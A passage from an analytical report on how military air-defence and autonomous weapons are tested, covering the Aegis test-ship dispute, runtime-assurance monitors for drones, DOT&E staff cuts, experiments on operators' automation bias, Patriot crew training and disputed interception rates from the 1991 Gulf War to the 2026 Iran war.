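In the 2010s, DOT&E and the Navy argued for years over whether to put Aegis on an uncrewed test ship. The Navy was developing the Flight III destroyer, which combines Aegis Baseline 10 with a new radar, the SPY-6. DOT&E wanted both installed on the test ship, as was the practice for other classes of warship. It calculated that safety rules would otherwise prevent the Navy from testing eight of the nine missile attacks in its own requirements for ACB 16. In August 2013 DOT&E rejected the Aegis test plan, partly because the plan lacked a credible simulation.

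In 2016 GAO described a dispute between the Navy and the testers over how to test Aegis. The Navy wanted to combine evidence from land sites, a crewed destroyer, the existing test ship and simulation. It argued that Aegis would perform consistently at different ranges and that close engagements were less demanding than distant ones, so a crewed destroyer could test the system at a safe distance. The testers replied that Aegis defeats missiles differently at close range, where several defences have to work at once and have very little time to stop missiles that may be manoeuvring. They considered it impossible to extrapolate from long range to short range.

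The Navy also planned to test the Evolved Sea Sparrow by firing it from the existing test ship, which had no Aegis. DOT&E objected that Aegis ships use the missile differently. It had pointed out in its 2014 report that the available data on supersonic targets came from ships with a different guidance mode or radar.

Converting the test ship would cost about $350 million, which the Navy thought was too much for the little it would learn. DOT&E estimated that converting and using the ship would add 1 to 2 per cent to the $50 billion or more the Navy planned to spend on 22 destroyers. The Navy could also have moved the radar and Aegis equipment to one of those destroyers afterwards.

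The testers had the stronger technical case. The Navy's plan assumed that Aegis works as well at short range as at long range, which the tests were needed to establish. Tests from crewed ships provide some evidence. DOT&E reported that in trials of earlier Aegis versions up to 2017, performance against high-diving targets was in line with past results. But those trials concerned the defence of a wider area against one target at a time.

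Experience with the Zumwalt class also supports the testers. Shots on the test ship exposed what DOT&E in 2019 called "severe problems", and the Navy paused the test programme to find the cause. Three missile events in 2021 revealed further limitations. These results show that close-range shots can find serious problems that a navy has missed in earlier testing, although they aren't evidence of faults in Aegis, because the Zumwalt has a different combat system. A few shots could have uncovered such problems and provided data to check the simulation, even though they could not have measured the probability of raid annihilation.

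Pentagon leaders mostly sided with the testers. A 2015 study by the department's cost assessment office found that equipping the existing test ship was the lowest-risk option. In November 2016 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the Navy to pay for it. The Navy complied at first, then removed the money. Despite a second order in May 2017, it had not restored the money by the time of DOT&E's fiscal year 2017 report, *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer/Air and Missile Defense Radar (AMDR)/Aegis Combat System*. In September 2022, DOT&E approved a test plan for the Flight III destroyers that uses the Combat System Test Bed, the simulation now due for accreditation in 2028.

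The Navy may soon have no test ship. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found the Paul F. Foster in poor condition. It had not been in dry dock since 2012, its steering controls kept losing communication, and workers cleaning a tank with low-pressure water had blown a hole in it. The best candidates to replace the ship were five old destroyers, but in October 2024 the Navy secretary extended their service with the fleet. Navy acquisition officials told GAO that they have no requirement for a test ship after fiscal year 2029, but the testers expect to need one well into the 2030s, because missiles keep improving and simulations still have to be checked against live shots.

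### The 2025 guidebook

Testing with live shots and an accredited simulation suits a ship whose designers can list the likely attacks, but it suits a drone with learned behaviour less well because nobody can list everything the drone might encounter. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice for such systems. It does not cover "automatic systems without complex rules", which probably include Phalanx.

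According to the guidebook, complete testing before deployment is often impossible. It recommends continuous testing, in which a single team tests from the earliest design until long after the weapon enters service, rather than finishing one stage of tests before starting the next. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which a simple program monitors the complex one while it runs and can put the system into a safe state. Testers can then try risky behaviour without losing the vehicle, and the monitor can stay in place after testing.

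An operator might send a drone to search a valley 3 kilometres wide and allow it to attack only inside the valley. The drone's search software is too complex to test in every situation, so engineers add a monitor that checks only the drone's position. At 30 metres per second, the drone travels up to 150 metres further while it reacts and turns, so the monitor has to act at least that far from the edge. It also has to allow for navigation error, which is at most 10 metres with satellite navigation. If an enemy jams the signal, the drone estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows by up to 1 metre per second. After t minutes of jamming, the monitor has to keep the drone's estimated position at least 150 + 10 + 60t metres from each edge.

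| Minutes of jamming | Distance kept from each edge | Width of valley the drone can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 m | 2,680 m |
| 10 | 760 m | 1,480 m |
| 20 | 1,360 m | 280 m |

After about 22 minutes, no part of the valley is still usable, so the monitor disarms the drone and ends the mission. With this monitor, a drone that drifts 1.2 kilometres off course in 20 minutes still can't attack a village outside the valley.

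The monitor also makes testing easier. It has few inputs, so engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove that it follows its rule. They no longer have to show that the search software would never fly the drone out of the valley, but they still have to show that the navigation error grows by no more than 1 metre per second. If it can grow by 2 metres per second, the drone could be 450 metres outside the valley after ten minutes while the monitor still calculates that it is inside.

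In adversarial testing, another of the guidebook's methods, a team playing the enemy might broadcast false satellite signals to the same drone instead of jamming the real ones. The monitor would then assume an error of 10 metres while the signals led the drone out of the valley. Engineers could respond by comparing the satellite position with readings from the drone's own motion sensors. The guidebook warns that a real enemy may not behave as testers assume.

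An assurance case, similar to a British safety case, would organise the results. Its top claim might be that the drone attacks only inside its assigned area. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support it, for example that the monitor detects every approach to the edge, that the limit on navigation error is correct, and that disarming works. The guidebook tells engineers to list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be wrong, such as false satellite signals. Listing them makes it harder to hide a weak assumption behind many test results, but the guidebook acknowledges that it is difficult to calculate how much confidence the whole case deserves.

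With task-based certification, officials approve a system for particular tasks, much as an army qualifies a soldier for one job at a time. They might approve a drone for searching open valleys in daylight, then add forests or night flights after more tests. This is a sensible way to keep a weapon within the conditions its tests cover. The comparison with soldiers is limited because software that recognises a tank in a field may miss it in an orchard, a mistake a soldier is less likely to make.

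None of these methods gives a simple rule for telling a military truck from a farmer's. According to the guidebook, safety boundaries are hard to define even for the monitors it recommends.

### Cuts to the test office

In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop work not required by law and to cut its staff. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. CBS News gives a higher starting figure of 118 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts, which fits the CBS figure better.

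Hegseth argued that much of the work of the Pentagon's independent test office was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected cuts to the office to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. Others, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, thought the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove independent oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous".

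A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense. CBS News reported that the cuts also affected the Institute for Defense Analyses, which provides much of the office's technical analysis.

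The office says it has kept its objectivity and independence. Its verdict on CP 22-1, published ten months after the order, shows that it can still report bad news about a major weapon, though it had reached that verdict in a classified report two months before the cuts. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to use more data from contractors and developmental tests, and to rely on simulation only after rigorous checks against physical tests. Using more of the existing data makes sense with so few staff. But contractors have an interest in good results, and the MEDUSA simulation shows how a manufacturer's model can overstate how well its product performs.

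Reduced oversight also makes a clean report less reassuring. Suppose one weapon in five has a serious fault. If testers find 90 per cent of such faults, a clean report still leaves a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault. If they find only half, the chance rises to 11 per cent.

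## Experiments and training studies on operators

A common answer to doubts about a weapon's software is that an operator is watching it. The value of that operator depends on how many of the machine's mistakes they stop. If the machine chooses a wrong target with probability e, and the operator stops a share c of those errors, the rate of unintended engagements is

e × (1 − c).

If a machine makes errors 1 per cent of the time, an operator who stops 90 per cent of them reduces the rate to 0.1 per cent, and one who stops 20 per cent reduces it to 0.8 per cent.

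Testers can estimate the machine's error rate, e, on a range or in simulation. The crew's catch rate, c, is harder to measure, partly because it can change when the machine does. Suppose a software update halves the error rate to 0.5 per cent. The crew now see fewer mistakes, so they check less carefully and stop only 70 per cent of them instead of 90. Unintended engagements then rise from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent.

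Operators also block shots they should allow. At the original error rate, 10 of every 1,000 shots the machine proposes are wrong. An operator who blocks nine of those, but also 5 per cent of the correct ones, blocks about 50 good shots, so roughly 85 per cent of the interventions are mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable algorithm aversion. It is the opposite of automation bias, and in air defence it leads to missed engagements.

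To stop an error, an operator has to be looking at the right track, recognise that something is wrong and act in time. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the operator stops only about 51 per cent of errors. Most experiments on operators study the second step, recognition.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple form of combat identification. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who oversaw the policy on autonomous weapons.) Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds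 they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

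But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who is guessing should usually accept advice from a well-tested aid. These participants did little better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds when chance would give 2.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about who trusts an AI too much, though it is good evidence about who follows its advice.

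In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report a later experiment that measured errors directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed an estimated 8.3 per cent of the AI's wrong advice and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

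This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets were volunteers from one course, took the test three years after the civilians and did much better in practice, getting 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it. They also cite surveys in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use. Attitudes recorded in surveys may not predict what people do at a console.

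The cadets would not necessarily stop 92 per cent of a weapon's errors, because an operator who independently makes the same mistake as the machine doesn't stop it either. According to the paper, it counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals suggest that it also counted trials in which the advice agreed. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice, and the paper counts 1,592. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, and wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer in 8 per cent of all cases, they would end up right about 69 per cent of the time. In the model above, they would then reduce a machine error rate of 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent rather than 0.08 per cent.

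The finding on algorithm aversion has the same problem. The paper reports that participants "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, with almost no difference between cadets and civilians. If that figure includes trials in which the participant's first answer was already correct, many of the "rejections" came from people who had no reason to change their answer.

### More automation and worse recovery

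In both identification experiments the machine only gave advice, but other experiments have compared different degrees of automation. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of these, covering tasks such as air traffic control and supervising several drones. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one.

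| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus tends to help until it fails, and then operators who relied on it more do worse. The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. By this division between analysis and choice, software that only labels a track as hostile is less risky than Phalanx's "recommend fire" display, even though a person fires the gun in both cases.

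The general trade-off is fairly well supported, but the evidence for that dividing line is thin. The figure of −0.90 seems to be the average of only two experiments, both co-written by two of the meta-analysis's authors. The correlations also show the direction of an effect but not its size, so they can't supply a value for c. Most participants were students. Software that misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile may also give no sign that anything is wrong, unlike a complete breakdown of automation, which forces the operator to take over the task.

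### Rare errors and long watches

The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. A weapon that erred so often would not enter service, and people may behave differently when mistakes are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If this holds for weapon crews, experiments with frequent errors overestimate how many errors a real crew would catch.

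Realistic experiments would take a long time. If the software misidentifies one track in 1,000 and a crew handles 50 tracks an hour, researchers need 2,000 hours of simulated watch to observe 100 errors. By comparison, the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey. Researchers can plant more errors to save time, but then the crew learns to expect them.

Long watches also test vigilance, the ability to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Hawley recalls that Major General Michael Vane, who headed the US Army's air defence branch in 2004, described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at such monitoring.

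The consequences of a lapse in attention depend on the weapon's mode. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, use a ten-level scale of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level six it acts unless the operator vetoes within a set time. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes roughly match these levels. If an operator were inattentive 30 per cent of the time and otherwise recognised 80 per cent of the machine's errors, they would stop 56 per cent of wrong shots in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, 86 per cent would be stopped, because nothing fires while the operator is inattentive. However, at least 30 per cent of real threats would get through for the same reason. Requiring consent protects against wrong shots during inattention, but it doesn't help if the operator approves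 whatever the machine proposes.

Survey respondents face no physical danger. Danger could make an operator quicker to accept a hostile label, or more anxious to check it for fear of killing friendly forces. It could also lead a crew to ignore correct information from a machine, as happened on the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. Weapon crews have more training than most experimental subjects, which should help them, but they also stand longer watches and see fewer errors. It is therefore unclear whether laboratory results underestimate or overestimate how well real crews perform.

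Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more experiments would settle this. They consider the meta-analysis's selection of studies reasonable, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and that experimental data can't reliably predict how people will perform in them. They would rather start from observations, and the Army's research on Patriot crews is closer to that approach.

### The Army's work with Patriot crews

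After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the crews' part in the shootdowns. Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train and operate. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the team recommended redesigning the operators' role so that they really controlled engagements, and raising their expertise. The Army's board of inquiry had criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation.

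*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a "Catch-22" in the operator's job. The Army automates a task because the machine should do it better than a person, then expects a person to notice when the machine does it wrong. An operator can do this only with knowledge the machine lacks or a better understanding of the situation.

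According to Hawley and Mares, experts in fast-moving situations seldom compare options one by one. They recognise a pattern, recall what worked before and imagine how it would work this time. For example, an operator who has seen many false tracks might notice that a supposed ballistic missile appeared halfway along its path without a launch warning, while one who has only rehearsed the button sequence sees the label "missile" and follows the drill.

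The team therefore proposed training in two stages. Crews would first master ordinary air battles, then practise confusing ones with unannounced surprises, and an expert would explain their mistakes immediately. Instructors would need many scenarios, because trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and start to game it.

Such training takes time. One American Patriot battalion expected crews to complete its highest certification within 270 days of a soldier's arrival. Israel took at least 31 months to fully certify a Patriot tactical control officer, and American air traffic controllers for long-distance flights needed 28 to 40 months. The actual gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the 270 days exclude earlier schooling. Hawley and Mares also cite a general rule of thumb that expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours, or about two years of full-time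 work. However, they give no evidence that Israeli crews misidentify fewer aircraft.

The team later tried its ideas with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using separate training equipment, new lessons and experienced operators as instructors. Hawley's 2011 article in the Armed Forces Journal reports positive results for both the training's effectiveness and how people received it. The article gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

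Army units could obtain the separate trainers, but there was little follow-up on the new style of instruction, which the team considered more important. Engineers also added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It replaced an improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby, which had its own dangers.

In 2017, Hawley reported that the Army had come to accept that Patriot was sometimes wrong. Courses covered incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But training had not become much longer, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's director of operational testing had also found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

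Frequent changes of post made this worse. If operators need two years to become proficient and move on after two and a half, only about a fifth of them are proficient at any time. Longer courses alone wouldn't solve that problem.

The programme's strength is that it studied real crews with real equipment over several years. However, the same small team diagnosed the problem, designed the remedy and judged the results, and it published no catch rate from before or after the changes. But Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the diagnosis wasn't just hindsight. The errors in later tests also suggest the trouble went beyond a few poor crews, but they don't show how much came from training and how much from Patriot's design.

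### Comparing Patriot and Aegis crews

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to isolate the effect of the organisation by comparing the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the two weapons have very similar automatic functions but that the services use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warned them that equipment could fail. CSET describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

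The contrast is plausible, and it fits Montgomery's finding that Aegis operators were reluctant to let the system fire by itself. But the comparison includes only one weapon per service, so the effects of training and doctrine can't be separated from those of technology. Navy crews may intervene more partly because Aegis's adjustable rules give them more ways to do so than Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode does. The reluctance Montgomery found also had technical causes, such as false radar tracks.

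The outcomes don't settle the matter, because Kahn and colleagues rely on the Patriot incidents of 2003 and a single Aegis disaster, the Vincennes in 1988, without counting the times either kind of crew decided correctly. The cases are also 15 years apart. In between, the Navy spent more than a decade studying how to train crews for ambiguous situations, so the Vincennes is a poor guide to how Navy crews would have performed in 2003.

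Some of the evidence for the Navy's caution is also ambiguous. The CSET report quotes a 1991 Navy manual warning sailors that IFF equipment may not be working properly. The same passage tells them to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. A crew that followed this guidance would distrust its equipment and still fire at a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

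Comparing Patriot's record in 1991 and 2003 is somewhat better, because the weapon and the service are the same. In 1991, Patriot batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft, and they shot down no friendly ones. In 2003, when automatic engagement was the default, they shot down two. This supports CSET's view that doctrine matters. But the software had also changed, and in 2003 it classified the two aircraft as missiles, so an order not to fire at aircraft might not have saved them.

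A controlled experiment could separate the effects of training and software design. Researchers could randomly assign Patriot crews to the usual course or to longer, expertise-based training, then give both groups the same simulated watch, in which the software makes the same wrong identifications. Any difference beyond chance in the share of errors each group catches would be due to the training. Researchers could then measure the effect of the design by repeating the watch with software that explains its identifications or lets crews set separate rules.

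## Interception records from combat

Nobody in combat knows which of the machine's answers are wrong, whereas laboratory researchers know because they planted the errors. Governments usually summarise combat results as an interception rate, the share of incoming weapons that a defence stopped. At best this rate measures missed engagements, and armies have struggled to count even those correctly.

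### The dispute over Patriot in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. About 80 reached the two countries or came near them, and Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of these, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. The Army put the success rate at 96 per cent in March 1991, then lowered it to 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992.

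The last figure amounts to 26 successes in 44 engagements. The Army believed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in 22 of the successes, and it credited Patriot with deflecting the Scud or weakening its explosion in the other four.

The Army had little data to support any of these rates. Patriot batteries mostly ran without recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would cause malfunctions. A battery's computer could register a "probable kill" even when the interceptor had exploded at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead. In Saudi Arabia, the Army often treated a lack of reported ground damage as evidence of success, although some units never looked for damage. One engineer inspected the sites of about a third of the Saudi engagements days or weeks later, by which time people had often filled in the craters.

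GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in only about 9 per cent of engagements, or roughly four Scuds. In another 16 per cent, it found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close. GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether Patriot had hit or missed in the other engagements.

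Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for that data in television footage. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993), they measured how far a Scud moved between two frames and used that distance as a scale. A camera takes 30 frames a second, so a Scud falling at 2 kilometres per second moves about 70 metres per frame when seen from the side. If the first frame of a Patriot explosion showed the Scud at least three times that distance away, they called the interception attempt a clear miss. The interceptor's fragments were lethal only within about 5 to 10 metres.

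By this method, 24 of 32 interception attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball overlapped the Scud on screen, so Postol and Lewis followed the Scud afterwards and looked for a flash or damage on the ground. Including those with less complete footage, they scored 29 engagements, about two-thirds of the total, and found 28 failures, one unclear case and no destroyed warheads.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist, objected that television recorded frames too slowly to distinguish hits from misses. Even after a perfect interception, the next frame would show the Scud beyond the explosion, so a hit would look like a miss. He was right about the delay, but it accounts for a gap no wider than the distance the Scud travelled between frames, and the gaps in the clear misses were at least three times that wide.

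Zimmerman also questioned whether the bright object in the videos was the warhead, since the modified Scuds tended to break up as they fell. Sullivan and colleagues checked this using the time each object took to fall. A warhead takes about 10 seconds to fall from 11 kilometres, while an empty fuel tank takes 25 to 50. The objects in the videos fell at the speed of a warhead. Duds could not explain most of the flashes on the ground either, because the Army had recorded only three duds among the Scuds that Patriot engaged.

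Zimmerman and authors from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that the criteria virtually guaranteed a verdict of failure. The objection has some merit, since Postol and Lewis counted some engagements as failures only because the warhead seemed to continue undisturbed. But 19 of their 29 engagements ended with a flash or extensive damage on the ground, and the Army's 59 per cent success rate allows only 18 failures among all 44 engagements. Even if Patriot deflected a couple of those 19 warheads, almost every other engagement would have to be a success for the Army's figure to be right.

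The physicists' panel agreed with Postol and Lewis on the method, although it did not measure the videos itself. The videos are good evidence that the Army's success rate was too high, but they don't show that the true rate was zero. Allowing for possible duplicates in the videos, Postol and Lewis found at least 26 failures, so Patriot could have succeeded against at most 18 of the 44 Scuds, or 41 per cent. GAO's four well-supported kills fit within that limit. The panel thought that combining the videos with the Army's classified data could have settled most of the disagreement.

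Ground damage was also hard to interpret. Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organisation MITRE, argued that Patriot must have worked because so many Scuds had caused so little devastation. But according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or landed as duds. The Army would have counted the same outcome as a success if a Patriot had been fired.

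### The Red Sea

American destroyers had more than 40 engagements off Yemen between October 2023 and the end of January 2024, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024), a Military.com article. They were shooting down drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement. The total does not include how many weapons the Houthis launched or interceptors the ships fired. Even if all 40 engagements succeeded, the failure rate could have been as high as 7 per cent, by the zero-failure formula at 95 per cent confidence.

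On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. It was the gun's first use in the campaign. Earlier interceptions had taken place at eight miles or more, according to four officials quoted in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official confirmed the interception but wouldn't say why the ship had used Phalanx rather than a longer-range weapon.

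Phalanx succeeded here, but the rest of the ship's defences may have failed. Aegis may have missed the target, detected it late or held fire for a good reason, and a count of interceptions doesn't distinguish between these cases. The reports also omit the gun's mode. At 300 metres per second, a missile one nautical mile away arrives in about six seconds, which makes automatic fire plausible, but a sailor could also have fired after seeing the "recommend fire" display. The interception is evidence that the gun can hit a real missile, but not that it can safely choose targets by itself.

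### Israel in 2024 and 2025

Iran's attacks on Israel left more independent evidence, because analysts could count craters and launches in videos and satellite images. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) estimates that about nine of some 120 ballistic missiles hit Israel in April 2024. About half malfunctioned after launch, according to the Washington Institute's *Can Iran Restore Its Missile Mojo?*.

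In October 2024 Iran used newer missiles and concentrated them on fewer targets. American and Iranian officials counted about 200 missiles, while Israel counted about 180. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that the roughly 20 missing from Israel's count failed before Israeli radar could see them. Launch videos support this, showing four failures among about 45 missiles. Analysts counted 44 or 45 impacts, including 32 at the Nevatim air base.

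Modern War Institute's *Iran's October Surprise* argues that some impacts were not failed interceptions, because Israel saved interceptors by ignoring some missiles heading for less valuable targets. It puts the interception rate at about half, while *Israel's Missile Defense Performance* (Knights and Dent, 2024) puts it at about three-quarters. The higher figure fits the crater count better if about 180 missiles arrived.

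During the 12-day war of June 2025, the Israeli army said it was shooting down 80 to 90 per cent of missiles and failing to stop 5 to 10 per cent, according to The New Arab's *Israeli army says air defences failing to intercept up to 10%* (2025). These ranges add up to 100 per cent only at their upper ends, so the army may not have tried to intercept some missiles. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* later gave a rate of 86 per cent. If Iran fired about 550 missiles, as the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported, about 77 escaped interception at that rate. Outside analysts have identified 50 to 60 impacts, and the other missiles may have failed in flight or fallen where nobody recorded them.

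Officials told the Wall Street Journal that American forces fired over 150 THAAD interceptors from land and about 80 SM-3s from ships in that war. Both are designed to hit ballistic missiles. Israel hasn't published how many Arrow interceptors it used, so the number of interceptors fired per incoming missile is unknown.

In their assessment of the 2024 attacks, Fetter and Wright (2025) caution that Israel was protecting a small area from missiles without countermeasures such as decoys. Defenses may not achieve a similar rate against an enemy that uses countermeasures.

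### The 2026 war with Iran

The Israeli military reported that Iran launched about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel between 28 February and 8 April 2026, and claimed to have intercepted about 92 per cent of them. By 27 March it had acknowledged nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases involving cluster warheads, which scatter many small bombs. An analyst quoted in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) called the official data "fragmentary". Cluster warheads also make it less clear what counts as an interception, because the bombs still land if an interceptor destroys the missile after it has released them.

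The United Arab Emirates initially published more detail. According to defence ministry figures in the Emirati newspaper Aletihad, the country's defences had destroyed 241 of 262 ballistic missiles by 10 March, while 19 had fallen into the sea and two had hit land. They had also intercepted 1,385 of 1,475 drones, or 94 per cent. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified the rates reported by the Emirates and Kuwait.

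| Campaign | Threats | Interceptors fired | Reported interceptions | Known leaks | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea, to January 2024 | Not given | Not given | More than 40 engagements | Not given | US military |
| Israel, April 2024 | About 120 missiles | Not given | Nearly half | 7–9 | Officials and analysts |
| Israel, October 2024 | About 200 missiles, 180 detected | Not given | About three-quarters of those detected | 44–45 | Officials and analysts |
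| Israel, June 2025 | 500–550 missiles | Over 150 THAAD, about 80 SM-3, unknown Israeli total | 86% | 50–60 | Israeli ministry; analysts for leaks |
| Israel, 2026 | About 650 missiles | Not given | About 92% | 39 by 27 March | Israeli military |
| Emirates, to 10 March 2026 | 262 missiles detected | Not given | 241 | 2 on land, 19 at sea | Emirati ministry |

The Israeli and Emirati rows cover only ballistic missiles. The Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that American forces fired 1,430 Patriot interceptors, 290 THAADs and 620 Standard Missiles of two types, but there is no matching count of targets.

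An official told Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, that by July American forces were letting some missiles through to save interceptors, but only when they judged that no American lives were at risk. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, refused to discuss the number and scale of Iran's strikes. Attacks on a base in Jordan in July killed three American soldiers.

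### How the denominator changes the rate

The denominator of an interception rate can be all launches, only the missiles judged dangerous, or only those the defence fired at. In the Emirati figures, the 19 missiles that fell into the sea might have been harmless ones the crews ignored or targets the interceptors missed.

| Denominator | Missiles | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| All launches, if a tenth failed before detection | 291 | 83% |
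| All detected | 262 | 92% |
| Judged dangerous, if the crews judged all 19 harmless | 243 | 99% |
| Engaged | 243 to 262 | 92–99% |

The ministry didn't publish the number of failed launches, so the first row uses the failure rate from Iran's attack in October 2024. The engaged row is a range because the ministry didn't say how many of the 19 its crews had fired at. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, implies a rate of 95 per cent, which doesn't match the ministry's numbers under any of these definitions.

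The right denominator for an interception rate depends on how the rate will be used. People under attack care how many missiles land near them, while an engineer assessing an interceptor needs to know how many shots hit. A rate that counts only the missiles a battery fired at can hide serious failures. It would leave out the Scud that destroyed an American barracks at Dhahran in 1991, because a clock error kept the Patriot battery from firing.

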